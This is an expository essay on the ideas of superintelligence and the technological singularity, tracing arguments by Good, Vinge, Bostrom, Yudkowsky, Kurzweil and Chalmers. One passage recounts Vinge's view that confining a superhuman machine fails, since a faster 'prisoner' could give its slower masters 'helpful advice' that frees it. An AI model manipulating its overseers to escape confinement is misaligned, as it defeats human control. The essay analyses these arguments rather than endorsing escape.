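# Superintelligence in the argument for a technological singularity, and the objections to its superlative form

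## What "superintelligence" and "singularity" mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical break in history that some writers expect once intelligence greater than human exists. Superintelligence is the usual name for that intelligence, and in most discussions it is a machine that far outdoes people at nearly every kind of thinking. The argument connecting the two ideas is that if people can build a machine that is better than they are at building machines, that machine can build a better one, and so on, and technical change might then run much faster than any human society has known. Mathematicians, philosophers, computer scientists and science-fiction writers have published versions of this argument since the 1960s, but they disagree about how soon the change would come, how fast it would be and how strange its results would be. They have also used both words for quite different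 things, so two people can argue about "the singularity" for some time before noticing that they are discussing separate claims.

### Von Neumann's remark

Writers usually trace the word "singularity" to Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend John von Neumann, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. Ulam recalls a conversation between them about how fast technology and ways of living were changing. He writes that this progress gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. The remark is a single sentence that directly follows von Neumann's worry that later generations might care less for abstract science, and it does not mention machine intelligence. Ulam paraphrases the conversation rather than quoting it, and he leaves it unclear which of the two men chose the word.

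Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the word "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) reprinted Ulam's sentence and remarked that von Neumann seemed to be "still thinking of normal progress". Vinge considered the creation of superhuman minds the essence of the event, and without them he expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". So the word already had two uses, one for accelerating change and one for the arrival of a new kind of mind.

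In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is no longer well behaved, for instance because it grows without limit. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) discusses a simple equation for the growth of knowledge, X′(t) = gX(t)^φ, where X is the stock of knowledge and g is a constant. If φ equals 1, knowledge doubles at regular intervals and is always finite. If φ is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Few people, if any, think this could happen in the real world. Sandberg complains that readers who see the word "singularity" assume somebody is predicting an infinity and dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. Such a model can still describe growth well for a while, until something it leaves out starts to matter.

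### Definitions of superintelligence

The oldest definition still in use comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In 1965, in a passage that Vinge quotes, Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that such machines would design better machines, which would design still better ones, and he called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion".

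Vinge wrote of greater-than-human intelligence in general, without listing the activities in which it must surpass people. He said it might come from a computer, a large network together with its users, people very closely coupled with machines, or biology. He also distinguished two ways of being more than human. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind of human quality that runs much faster. He gave the example of a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, one day for the masters gives the prisoner about 2,700 years to plan an escape.

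"Strong superhumanity" is a mind better in kind, though Vinge admitted that it is hard to say precisely what that would be like. He imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed, and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. He clearly expected that it would not, but allowed that a dog's mind might do better if someone cleverly rewired it first. The example separates speed from quality, but a separate argument is needed to establish that anything could surpass people in the way people surpass dogs.

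In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and wisdom among those fields, as well as creativity in science. It could be a computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious. The wording that has become standard comes from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which defines it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

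The book also distinguishes three forms, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to it, summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but so much faster that the outside world would seem very slow to it. This is what Vinge calls weak superhumanity. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It is strongest at jobs that divide into parallel parts, and adding members or organising them better can improve it. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all. Pablo and Leo, in *Quality superintelligence*, add that it thinks at least as fast as a typical human mind, which makes it close to Vinge's strong superhumanity.

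| Definition | Standard of comparison | Scope | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965: ultraintelligent machine | any one person, "however clever" | all intellectual activities | "far" |
| Vinge, 1993: weak superhumanity | a human mind of the same quality | whatever that mind can do | speed only |
| Vinge, 1993: strong superhumanity | human minds generally | left open | a difference in kind |
| Bostrom, 1998: superintelligence | "the best human brains" | practically every field | "much smarter" |
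| Bostrom, 2014: superintelligence | humans | virtually all domains of interest | "greatly" |

Good wrote "all", so a single exception disqualifies a machine. A machine that outthinks everyone at physics, law and engineering but writes worse poems than the best living poet is not ultraintelligent. Bostrom's "practically every" and "virtually all" allow that exception but don't specify how many exceptions are too many, and "of interest" doesn't specify whose interest. None of the definitions attaches a number to "far", "much" or "greatly".

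Good and Bostrom (in 1998) both compare the machine with individual people, but groups do most of the work that an intelligence explosion would have to speed up. Bostrom estimated that producing a new computer chip takes about 400 engineers. A machine could be better than each of those engineers and still get less done than all of them together.

In 1998, Bostrom argued that companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences. They can do things no individual could, but they are not intellects, and they do worse than one brain at many tasks. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. His 2014 definition of collective superintelligence now allows a system made of many minds to qualify if it vastly outperforms every existing cognitive system across many general fields. Present-day science still doesn't qualify, because it is one of those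 existing systems, but a much better organised humanity might.

Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated Vinge's idea on the email list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists. One of them, Damien Sullivan, argued that firms and markets are already superintelligences. He pointed out that companies build Boeing 747s even though no single person fully understands one. By that definition, the singularity has already happened or is happening now. Sullivan and Bostrom could agree on what companies can do and still disagree about whether superintelligence exists, because they define the word differently.

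### The claims inside "singularity"

"Singularity" is even more ambiguous than "superintelligence". Sandberg listed nine meanings from the literature, including the moment when growth stops accelerating and begins to slow, which is close to the opposite of runaway growth. He also found several meanings in Vinge's essay alone.

In a 1998 comment on that essay, Bostrom split Vinge's singularity into three claims: that minds far beyond the human will exist ("superintelligence"), that progress will become extremely fast ("verticality"), and that nothing useful can be known about what comes afterwards ("unpredictability"). If the first two claims prove true but people can still foresee a fair amount, one could say either that Vinge misdescribed the singularity or that there was no singularity. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, though one worth settling so that people do not talk past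 one another. He doubted unpredictability even if the other two claims are true. It is a very strong claim because it rules out any knowledge of the later world. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to steer events, since no one could tell where any choice would lead.

When Vinge joined the debate among Finney and colleagues, he summarized his position more mildly than in his essay. He said that superhuman intelligence looks like a plausible outcome of continued technical progress, and that the progress it brings would be "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier advances. This version treats unpredictability as a matter of degree rather than an absolute limit, and it drops the claim that progress becomes vertical. Vinge left the pace open, with both a "hard takeoff" and a "soft takeoff" possible, and later explained the two terms in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*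 (2005). A soft takeoff takes years, and people may dispute when it began and ended, while a hard takeoff is over in a very short time.

The economist Robin Hanson had tried to keep the 1998 debate focused on Vinge's concept, but he gave up at this point. He wrote that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean just that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". This is a fair reading of Vinge's summary, but less fair to his 1993 essay, where he argued that progress would become much more rapid once greater-than-human minds were driving it.

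Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, classified whole arguments rather than individual claims, which Bostrom had classified earlier. His 2007 post on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describes three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

The accelerating-change school, whose best-known member is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong form of this view adds that progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, which can be used to predict roughly when artificial intelligence will arrive. Von Neumann's remark fits this school's core claim, if it fits any school's.

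Vinge represents the event-horizon school. Its core claim is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future stranger than most science fiction. The strong version is that nobody can predict that future at all. To know where IBM's chess computer Deep Blue will move, you would have to play chess at its level, and to predict anything a superhuman mind might do, you would have to be as intelligent as it is.

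Good and Yudkowsky belong to the intelligence-explosion school, which argues that because intelligence produces technology, a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version of the claim, the loop runs away like a nuclear chain reaction because each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.9, a first improvement leads to about nine more before the process dies out. If it is 1.1, the process grows until something outside it, such as a physical limit, stops it.

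Yudkowsky's main observation is that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, some forecasts for the year 2099 extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. These forecasts contradict both the strong event-horizon claim, under which no such forecast is possible, and the strong explosion claim, under which the old pace would no longer hold. Sandberg treats these schools as a later discussion of Bostrom's split, but they do not quite match it. Verticality means a great jump in speed, whereas Kurzweil's curves continue the existing trend without a jump.

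Superintelligence also plays a different role in each school. In the accelerating change school, it is one milestone on a curve that would rise anyway. In the event horizon school, it makes the future unpredictable, and in the intelligence explosion school, it is the outcome of the explosion. Some recent work on intelligence explosions has moved away from the comparison with people. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* sorts explosions by which improvements AI has to drive: software alone, software and chip technology, or those two plus chip production.

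### Comparative and superlative claims

A comparative claim is that a system meets or beats a stated standard at a stated task. A superlative claim is that a system far surpasses everyone at everything or nearly everything. The two are easy to confuse because "better than any human" can occur in both.

The claim that a program beats every human at chess is comparative, despite the word "every", because it concerns one game with agreed rules and a ranking of the best players. When Deep Blue won its match against the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, people could record the score without settling what intelligence is. Winning at chess also didn't give Deep Blue any ability to design its successor.

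The claim that a system does AI research as well as a good researcher is harder to test. Testers have to choose the projects, set the time and computing budget, and find judges, who may disagree. But they can specify in advance what would count as failure, so this claim is comparative too. Such a system need not surpass any good researcher, and it may be very bad at diplomacy or poetry, but its one skill is building AI, which is the work an intelligence explosion consists of.

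Good's machine "far surpasses" everyone at every intellectual activity. Confirming that would require a complete list of intellectual activities, the best person at each, and a margin that counts as "far". No such list exists. A single activity at which some person still does better would refute the claim. A machine that met Good's definition would also win at chess and do at least as well as a good researcher, but a machine could do both and still fall far short of the definition.

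Critics of the singularity object to different parts of this vocabulary. Some accept that machines may become much smarter than people but deny that a sudden break would follow. Others deny that intelligence is a single quantity, and so doubt that a machine could be "smarter than everyone at everything". Others, including the rhetorician Dale Carrico, object to the language itself, arguing that it gives machines the attributes of a god and presents a faith as a forecast.

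## Good and Vinge: superintelligence as the cause of the break

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only three sentences for the argument that singularity writers have quoted ever since. He had known computers almost from their beginning. As Banks (1996) relates in *A Conversation with I. J. Good*, he broke codes at Bletchley Park during the Second World War and worked for part of that time as the main statistician in a team led by Alan Turing. The three sentences are dense, and the argument is easier to judge with its steps written out separately:

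1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would then follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make,
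6. provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Up to line 3, the argument rests almost entirely on the definition. If a machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, and design is an intellectual activity, then the machine surpasses people at design. Nobody has to show separately that it has a talent for engineering. A critic can still deny that such a machine is possible.

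Even this part of the argument has a small gap. By "even better" machines, Good must mean machines better than the ultraintelligent machine itself, since an intelligence explosion requires them, but his definition only makes the machine a better designer than any person. The gap closes if the machine is the best its human designer could produce, because a better designer could then produce a better machine. But this works only if one person designed it, since the definition does not require the machine to outdo a team. The step is also weaker if the builders copied the brain without understanding it, which Good thought possible.

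A profile of Good on Gizmodo calls the passage a "simple and elegant proof". That is a fair description of lines 1 to 3, but not of line 4. Line 4 says that human intelligence would be left far behind, which is true by definition once the first such machine exists, and that there would be an intelligence explosion, which does not follow. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 percent better, that one designs a successor 5 percent better, the next manages 2.5 percent, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine designs a better one, as line 3 requires, but none is ever more than about 21 percent better than the first. For an explosion, the gains must not dwindle like this, and each generation must not take much longer than the one before. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but he gave no calculation.

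The proviso in line 6 is also odd, because the machine must already be cooperative before people can learn from it how to keep it under control. Good leaves the proviso out when he restates the claim as a forecast. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, that it would be the last invention people need make, and that it would transform society in an "unimaginable" way.

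### Good's earlier versions

Good had published the idea at least twice before, and neither earlier version depends on the definition. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture for IBM, Good (1959) requires only a machine that is "good enough", at a cost of perhaps $100 million. People could use it to design a better one, and at that point an explosion "will clearly occur". The machine doesn't have to be good at unrelated tasks such as writing poetry. But with this weaker requirement, the first inference no longer follows automatically, because someone has to find out how good at design a machine must be to be "good enough".

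The lecture also gives a reason to expect the change to be fast, which the 1965 passage does not. Good thought that a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it came close to some critical size. If so, the world would go very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He favoured simulating intelligence on ordinary computers because that would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. Whether the machines brought Utopia or the extermination of the human race would depend on how they handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

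Three years later, Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described how people might reach the starting point. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years involved human forms, so he guessed that the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, and a baby Newton only a small percentage more than that. The builders could then educate the machine, teach it how it was constructed, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good called a development "explosive" if it was far faster than any science had seen, which is a loose standard but one that could be checked.

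Good was also more doubtful in 1962 than in the famous passage. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. Computers might become superb at retrieving information, translate languages, and write uninspired music and poetry, but go no further. In that case the explosion would have to come from specially bred human geniuses. But he thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists. The book's editor raised a separate worry in a bracketed note, that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would make slow progress on them.

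### The paper around the passage

Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, though he had already named extermination as a possible result of the same invention. He spends few pages on consequences. Most of the paper's fifty or so pages are about how brains store memories and meanings, because he thought that designing the machine would require a better understanding of the brain, human thought, or both.

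The psychologist Donald Hebb suggested that a concept corresponds to a large group of neurons active together, which he called a cell assembly. Good's "subassembly" theory modifies this idea. In his 1959 lecture, Good compared such groups to a way of indexing documents on punched cards. Each index term gets its own random pattern of holes, and a card on several subjects carries all their patterns overlaid. With enough positions on the card, the patterns seldom get mixed up. In the same way, one neuron could belong to a great many groups, and the brain could keep a large share of its neurons active at once instead of reserving one neuron for each concept.

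Good wanted the theory because he thought that memory and meaning would need some physical form in the machine, as they have in the brain. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" with very many parts working in parallel, even if each part ran a million times faster than a neuron. He did not guess how later machines would work, because ultraintelligent machines would design them, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He predicted how the first machine would work and roughly what would follow, but he limited what he claimed to know, rather as Vinge later did.

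### Vinge's case in 1993

Vinge thought Good had described the runaway correctly but had not followed up its most disturbing consequences. He wrote that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. This removes the last two lines of Good's argument, because a machine that does not serve people would not spare them the trouble of inventing.

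Vinge was also less particular than Good about where the intelligence comes from. He listed four routes, and all but the biological one depend on better hardware. He based his date on the steady growth of computer power, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He counted the number of routes as a reason for confidence, but it is a weaker reason than it appears, because a stall in hardware would block three of them at once.

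Vinge called using machines to improve people "intelligence amplification". He thought it very likely an easier route to superhuman intelligence than artificial intelligence, since nature had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. He supposed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He proposed human-computer teams at chess tournaments, and thought that of all such projects the Internet was advancing fastest. He had also hoped intelligence amplification would be safer, but concluded that it might not be, because people carry a long evolutionary history of deadly competition and a mind built from nothing might turn out gentler. If the person at the workstation is already a little more than human, though, superhuman intelligence comes by degrees, which fits poorly with a single event that starts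 the break.

Vinge argues by analogy with evolution that greater intelligence would speed up progress. Animals adapt and sometimes invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which must test every variation in the real world. People can test ideas in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A machine that ran such tests much faster still would be as far from the human past as people are from the lower animals.

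This is the most useful part of Vinge's case because it explains how a mind that merely runs faster could matter, even if it never has a new kind of insight. But a trial in the head is only as accurate as the model behind it. A chess program can play out millions of positions because it has the complete rules. Nobody has complete rules for how a new drug acts in a patient, so researchers have to give it to patients and wait for the results. The analogy is therefore strong for research that resembles chess, but weaker when the research depends on real trials like these.

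Vinge then adds that there "seems no reason" why faster progress would not include the creation of still more intelligent entities in less time. This restates Good's line 4 more cautiously. Like Good, Vinge gives no rate of improvement.

Vinge argued next that nobody could prevent the singularity if it was possible at all. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a law against such advances only ensures that someone else makes them first. He thought this would hold even if every government were in deadly fear of the outcome, though he gave no separate reason why frightened governments could not police one another. The argument is also in tension with his remark about rabbits. Rivals race to build the machine because they expect to benefit from it, but if it will be nobody's tool, the winner gets no lasting advantage. Vinge could reply that the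 rivals will not see this in time, or that every step before the last still brings an advantage.

Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology, agreed that superhuman machines were coming but thought that people could confine them, physically or by built-in rules, and examine their results safely. Vinge thought confinement impractical. He compared a physically confined machine to a prisoner whose masters think more slowly than he does, and who could eventually give them "helpful advice" that incidentally set him free. He also argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the dangerous version. The prisoner's only necessary advantage is speed, so the prisoner argument, if sound, applies to weak superhumanity and does not require a mind that surpasses people at everything or thinks in some new way.

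Vinge drew on his own trade, science fiction, to support the claim that people cannot see past the event. Writers of "hard" science fiction try to work out in detail what technology will make possible, and more and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once placed the unknowable millions of years away, but when they extrapolated carefully they now found it in the near future, and even stories about travel between the planets seemed to belong beyond the wall. This is evidence about what novelists can write, and portraying a character's thoughts is much harder than predicting one or two things the character will do.

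Hal Finney made a similar point in the 1998 debate with colleagues. People often say that humans would understand superhuman minds no better than insects understand humans. Finney replied that insects cope with humans fairly well. Butterflies avoid people as they avoid other large animals, and lice and cockroaches thrive alongside them. An insect's model of the world is crude, but it covers humans about as well as it covers anything else. People might likewise predict some simple things about superhuman minds while understanding almost nothing of their thoughts. Vinge's wall would then still block novelists, but others could make some predictions about what lies beyond it.

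### "The essence of the Singularity"

Vinge called superhuman minds the essence of the event, and his account of what would happen without them explains why. He considered the possibility that the philosophers and physicists who denied that machines could think were right, or that the brain was far more powerful than most people supposed. At a workshop in 1992, most participants expected computers to match the brain in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed. If they were right, Vinge reckoned, the gap might be a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubled every two years, the smaller gap would close in about 20 years and the larger one in about 66.

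If the singularity never happened, Vinge wrote, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because chips would become too complicated for people to design and nobody would have managed to automate the design work. There would be some very powerful hardware and splendid signal processing, but nothing would ever "wake up". People would probably see this period as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress.

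So in Vinge's account, computer power keeps growing only if something more intelligent than unaided people takes over the design work. Superhuman intelligence is therefore a cause of the later progress rather than a result of it. He is not wholly consistent about this, since he also uses the trend in hardware to predict when superhuman minds will arrive. But the two claims are compatible if the trend lasts until those minds exist and they are responsible for the progress after that.

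He also named some signs that the singularity was approaching. Machines would replace people in higher and higher jobs, until only a small and shrinking elite did truly productive work. Radical ideas would become commonplace ever faster. He thought the delay had already fallen from decades to about eighteen months, though he allowed that his own imagination might be failing with age. The singularity would probably surprise even the researchers who set it off. These signs are less useful than the predicted levelling-off, because a world with good automation and no superhuman minds might show most of them too.

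### What remained in 1998

By the time of the 1998 debate, Vinge had reduced his thesis to two mild claims, that superhuman intelligence is plausible and that the progress it brings would be harder to understand. He still held the stronger opinion that the most likely future was a very hard takeoff, starting from large numbers of small connected computers. He ranked second a future with no singularity at all, because people never learn to manage the complexity of software. He had described a similar failure in 1993.

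Hanson complained that these dramatic opinions about timing and speed were no longer part of the concept, and that Vinge would not elaborate on them or defend them. His complaint had some merit. The second claim nearly follows from the first, since a mind better in kind than ours would probably do things we find hard to understand. It is still disputable, because a cleverer mind might also be better at explaining itself. But that debate would not address whether technical change becomes very fast, the question Hanson had wanted to examine.

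Vinge defended the word "singularity". Another participant, Michael Lorrey, argued that the singularity is a horizon, which people never reach because they see further as they become more intelligent. Vinge agreed that someone who became superhuman would see it that way. But he expected a change as large as the difference between a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, and a human, and he thought "horizon" suggested that the person would still be the same individual afterwards. It would be similarly strange to say that a four-cell embryo moves on to better things when it turns into a child.

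### Kurzweil's trend

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defines the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it irreversibly transforms human life. The definition does not mention superhuman intelligence. His key idea is that technological change is accelerating and the powers of technology are growing exponentially. He treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution and holds that any evolutionary process speeds up in this way, a principle he calls the law of accelerating returns.

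In Kurzweil's account, each stage supplies the tools for the next. His short statement for Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004) gives the example of computers, which engineers first designed on paper and assembled by hand, whereas computers now work out many details of their successors. He expects the acceleration to "continue" when technology takes full control of its own progress, while Good would have said that the explosion starts there. Kurzweil thinks the feedback loop has been running all along, so he does not treat the moment when people drop out of it as a break.

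Kurzweil estimates that the rate of progress doubles every decade. By that estimate, the twentieth century amounts to about 20 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, and the twenty-first to about 20,000. If the first decade of the new century brings 20 years' worth and each later decade brings twice as much as the one before, ten decades bring 20,460. But there is no agreed way to measure a "year of progress". People can count transistors on a chip, but it is much less clear how to combine that count with a new vaccine in a single measure.

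He also says that the trend is now reaching the "knee of the curve", where exponential growth becomes noticeable, and he compares it to lily pads that cover less than 1 percent of a lake and, seven doublings later, all of it. The comparison conveys well how exponential growth surprises people, but an exponential curve has no knee. Where it seems to bend depends on the scale of the graph, so the knee cannot show that the present is special. The lily pads also have to stop spreading once they cover the lake. Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies reach limits, but answers that when one way of computing levels off, another takes its place, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes. He expected three-dimensional molecular circuits to follow the flat chip.

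For Kurzweil, superhuman intelligence is a result of accelerating progress. According to the summary line above his article *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine*, technology is advancing so much faster all the time that intelligent machines will soon surpass the people who made them, and later machines will surpass the machines that made them. The second half could have come from Good, but the first differs from his argument. Good defined his machine as surpassing humans, whereas Kurzweil expects the trend to produce such machines. In Kurzweil's book, people also merge with the technology that surpasses them, and only those who stay unenhanced experience a rupture. Growth becomes so steep that it looks vertical to them, though he says explicitly that it remains finite.

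Kurzweil published a sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, in 2024. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has repeatedly claimed that by 2029 an AI will do everything any human can do, and he expects the singularity in 2045, with the merger multiplying human intelligence a billionfold. By the same account, he treats the exponential trend as proof that the singularity is inevitable. A past trend cannot prove that, but it can be good evidence about the near future if its causes still operate.

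Kurzweil therefore has to show three things that Good can ignore: that his many curves belong to one process, that this process continues after each particular technology ends, and that growing computer power turns into intelligence. He does not need a first ultraintelligent machine to start the acceleration. His claim that machines will hold all human knowledge and skill, including moral and emotional intelligence, is as superlative as Good's definition, but the acceleration does not depend on it.

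Good's argument does not depend on a history of progress. It would be just as strong after a century of stagnation, provided that someone could still build a machine better than people at designing machines. But Good has to show that better designs would keep coming, and quickly, whereas Kurzweil can infer this from his curve if the curve is sound. Vinge's argument is closer to Good's. He has less to prove in one respect, because any of four routes would be enough and he does not require superiority at everything. But he also has to defend his claims that nobody can prevent the event or see beyond it.

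One version of the argument can be true while another is false. Suppose progress in chips stopped for good next year, and a laboratory then used existing chips to build a machine that designed better machines than any team of engineers could, and the machines improved very rapidly from there. Good would be right and Kurzweil wrong. Suppose instead that machines surpassed people at every kind of work while technology kept speeding up along its old curve, with no jump. Kurzweil's singularity would have happened, but Good's explosion would not. Vinge's 1993 essay would have been wrong about the pace, though both of his 1998 claims could still be true.

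## Chalmers, Bostrom and Yudkowsky: the premises made explicit

Good's argument had two gaps. His definition did not guarantee that an ultraintelligent machine could design anything better than itself, and he gave no reason to think that each improvement would lead to another of similar size. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers tried to close both gaps and wrote the argument out as numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is wrong.

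He replaces Good's one machine with three levels. "AI" is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", which is his term for superintelligence, is far more intelligent still: say, at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises and a conclusion, and Chalmers qualifies each of them with the words "absent defeaters":

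1. AI will exist before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long.

Good required his first machine to far surpass humans in "all the intellectual activities." Chalmers instead distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence, so a reader can accept that machines will match people and still deny that they will go much further. Vast superiority to humans becomes part of the conclusion, because the system that starts the process only has to be slightly more intelligent than the cleverest human. Chalmers also drops the requirement that a machine excel at every intellectual activity, so one that writes bad poems can still count as more intelligent than humans. He assumes instead, for the time being, that a single measure of intelligence applies to every system.

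Chalmers keeps the time scales deliberately loose, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades. He can therefore answer the complaint that people, including Good, have been predicting thinking machines for decades and getting the date wrong. He thought the main difficulty was finding the right software, so he distrusted forecasts based on hardware trends. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but gave it a better than even chance before 2100. But with time scales this loose, every premise would still be true if it took thirty years to get from AI to AI+ and another thirty to get to AI++, and many people living through that would not notice a sudden break. Chalmers suspected that the later steps would take only years, but his stated argument doesn't include that claim.

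A "defeater" is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers's examples are disasters such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest in building such systems, and active prevention. The clause answers the objection that nobody can promise such things won't happen. It doesn't make the argument trivial, because not everything that would prevent a singularity counts as a defeater. If better minds turn out to be too hard to design, for example, a premise is false.

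Chalmers admits that a lack of resources could count either as a defeater or as a sign that the capacity was never there. A critic who says that the machines would run out of computing power long before they became superintelligent has therefore refuted the argument if the shortage shows a lack of capacity, but has agreed with it and added that a defeater is likely if the shortage counts as a defeater. This ambiguity is a weakness because shortages are among the most likely things to stop such a process.

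### Getting to AI, and a little beyond

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The emulation argument is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that such a simulation would be AI. The evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it much faster.

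John Lucas and Roger Penrose argued from mathematical logic that a computer could not do what a brain does, and Hubert Dreyfus argued the same from the way people actually think. Chalmers replies that an AI need not be an ordinary computer. Penrose, for example, thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that follow no algorithm, but he allows that these processes are mechanical, so engineers could build a device that uses them too. John Searle and Ned Block objected that a perfect imitation of a person might have no mind. Chalmers avoids this objection by defining intelligence, for this argument, entirely by behaviour. A machine that produced superintelligent designs would transform the world just as much if it had no inner life.

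That leaves the view that something nonphysical helps to run the brain. Chalmers sees little evidence for it but does not consider the question entirely settled. The evolutionary argument is weaker than the emulation argument because evolution may have needed a very long and complicated history or a lot of luck. Chalmers mentions both possibilities and claims only that the argument stands until someone rebuts it.

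The second premise depends on the idea of an "extendible method", a way of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent ones. Sexual reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible because, as Chalmers points out, better sex does not produce more intelligent babies. Brain emulation isn't clearly extendible either, because past a certain point, copying a brain more accurately doesn't make the copy more intelligent. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution do seem extendible, since people can nearly always improve a program or a learning algorithm. Chalmers thinks that if the first AI is an emulation, it would help researchers find an extendible method.

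This device answers the objection that human intelligence might happen to be the limit of what people can build. A critic now has to explain why a method that got from nothing to human level would stop there, which would be an odd coincidence. The weak point is the word "easily". A training method that needs ten times the computing power for each modest gain can be improved, but whether it can be improved easily enough to count as extendible depends on the developer's budget. Chalmers derives the rest of the second premise from the definition, so a critic can attack the premise only on this point.

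### The proportionality thesis

The third premise contains Good's intelligence explosion. Chalmers calls the first AI+ AI₁, its creator AI₀, and the difference in intelligence between them δ. If each machine from AI₁ onward can build another that surpasses it by at least δ, and enough steps of size δ add up to superintelligence, then superintelligence follows by mathematical induction.

The argument depends on each machine being able to design one more intelligent than itself. Chalmers supports this premise with his "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Good's argument lacks this step. If AI₁ is more intelligent than AI₀, it can design a system correspondingly more intelligent than the best AI₀ could design. Since AI₀ could design AI₁, AI₁ can design a system more intelligent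 than itself.

The repair is an improvement but incomplete, because it has the same problem with teams as Good's argument. AI+ only has to surpass the most intelligent individual human. If AI₀ is a large laboratory, the series would therefore have to start later, with a machine that outperforms the whole organisation that made it.

Chalmers also considers how the thesis might fail. The gains might keep halving, which would also stop Good's explosion. He thinks such diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he doubts them because small differences in ability seem to produce large differences in results. Turing's design capacities were not so very far above an average person's, yet he designed a computer, and the average person designs nothing of importance. The example is suggestive, but it concerns only one step. It shows that a somewhat better designer can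 produce something much more valuable, but it doesn't show whether that product would be a better designer by a similar amount.

Another objection is that supporters and critics of the argument can each choose a scale of intelligence that suits them. The same machines could improve by equal steps for ever on one scale and hardly improve at all on another, such as a logarithmic scale. Chalmers answers by allowing only scales that agree reasonably well with ordinary judgements about who is more intelligent. He also suggests treating δ as a ratio and superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as a hundred times. Each machine must then exceed the last by at least that ratio, so the steps cannot keep shrinking. If each machine is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, 49 generations are enough. But it remains a matter of judgement whether "a hundred times as intelligent"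 corresponds to the distance between a person and a mouse.

Chalmers makes the thesis easier to defend by narrowing it. It only has to hold for one type of system that people can build, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. A limit set by the laws of physics therefore matters only if it is close to human level, and Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently come near such a limit.

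The induction also doesn't establish how quickly the steps would follow one another. To justify "soon after", Chalmers adds that AI+ would run on hardware much faster than a brain, so the later steps would take less time than the first. He treats increases in speed and intelligence as separate, and either could happen without the other.

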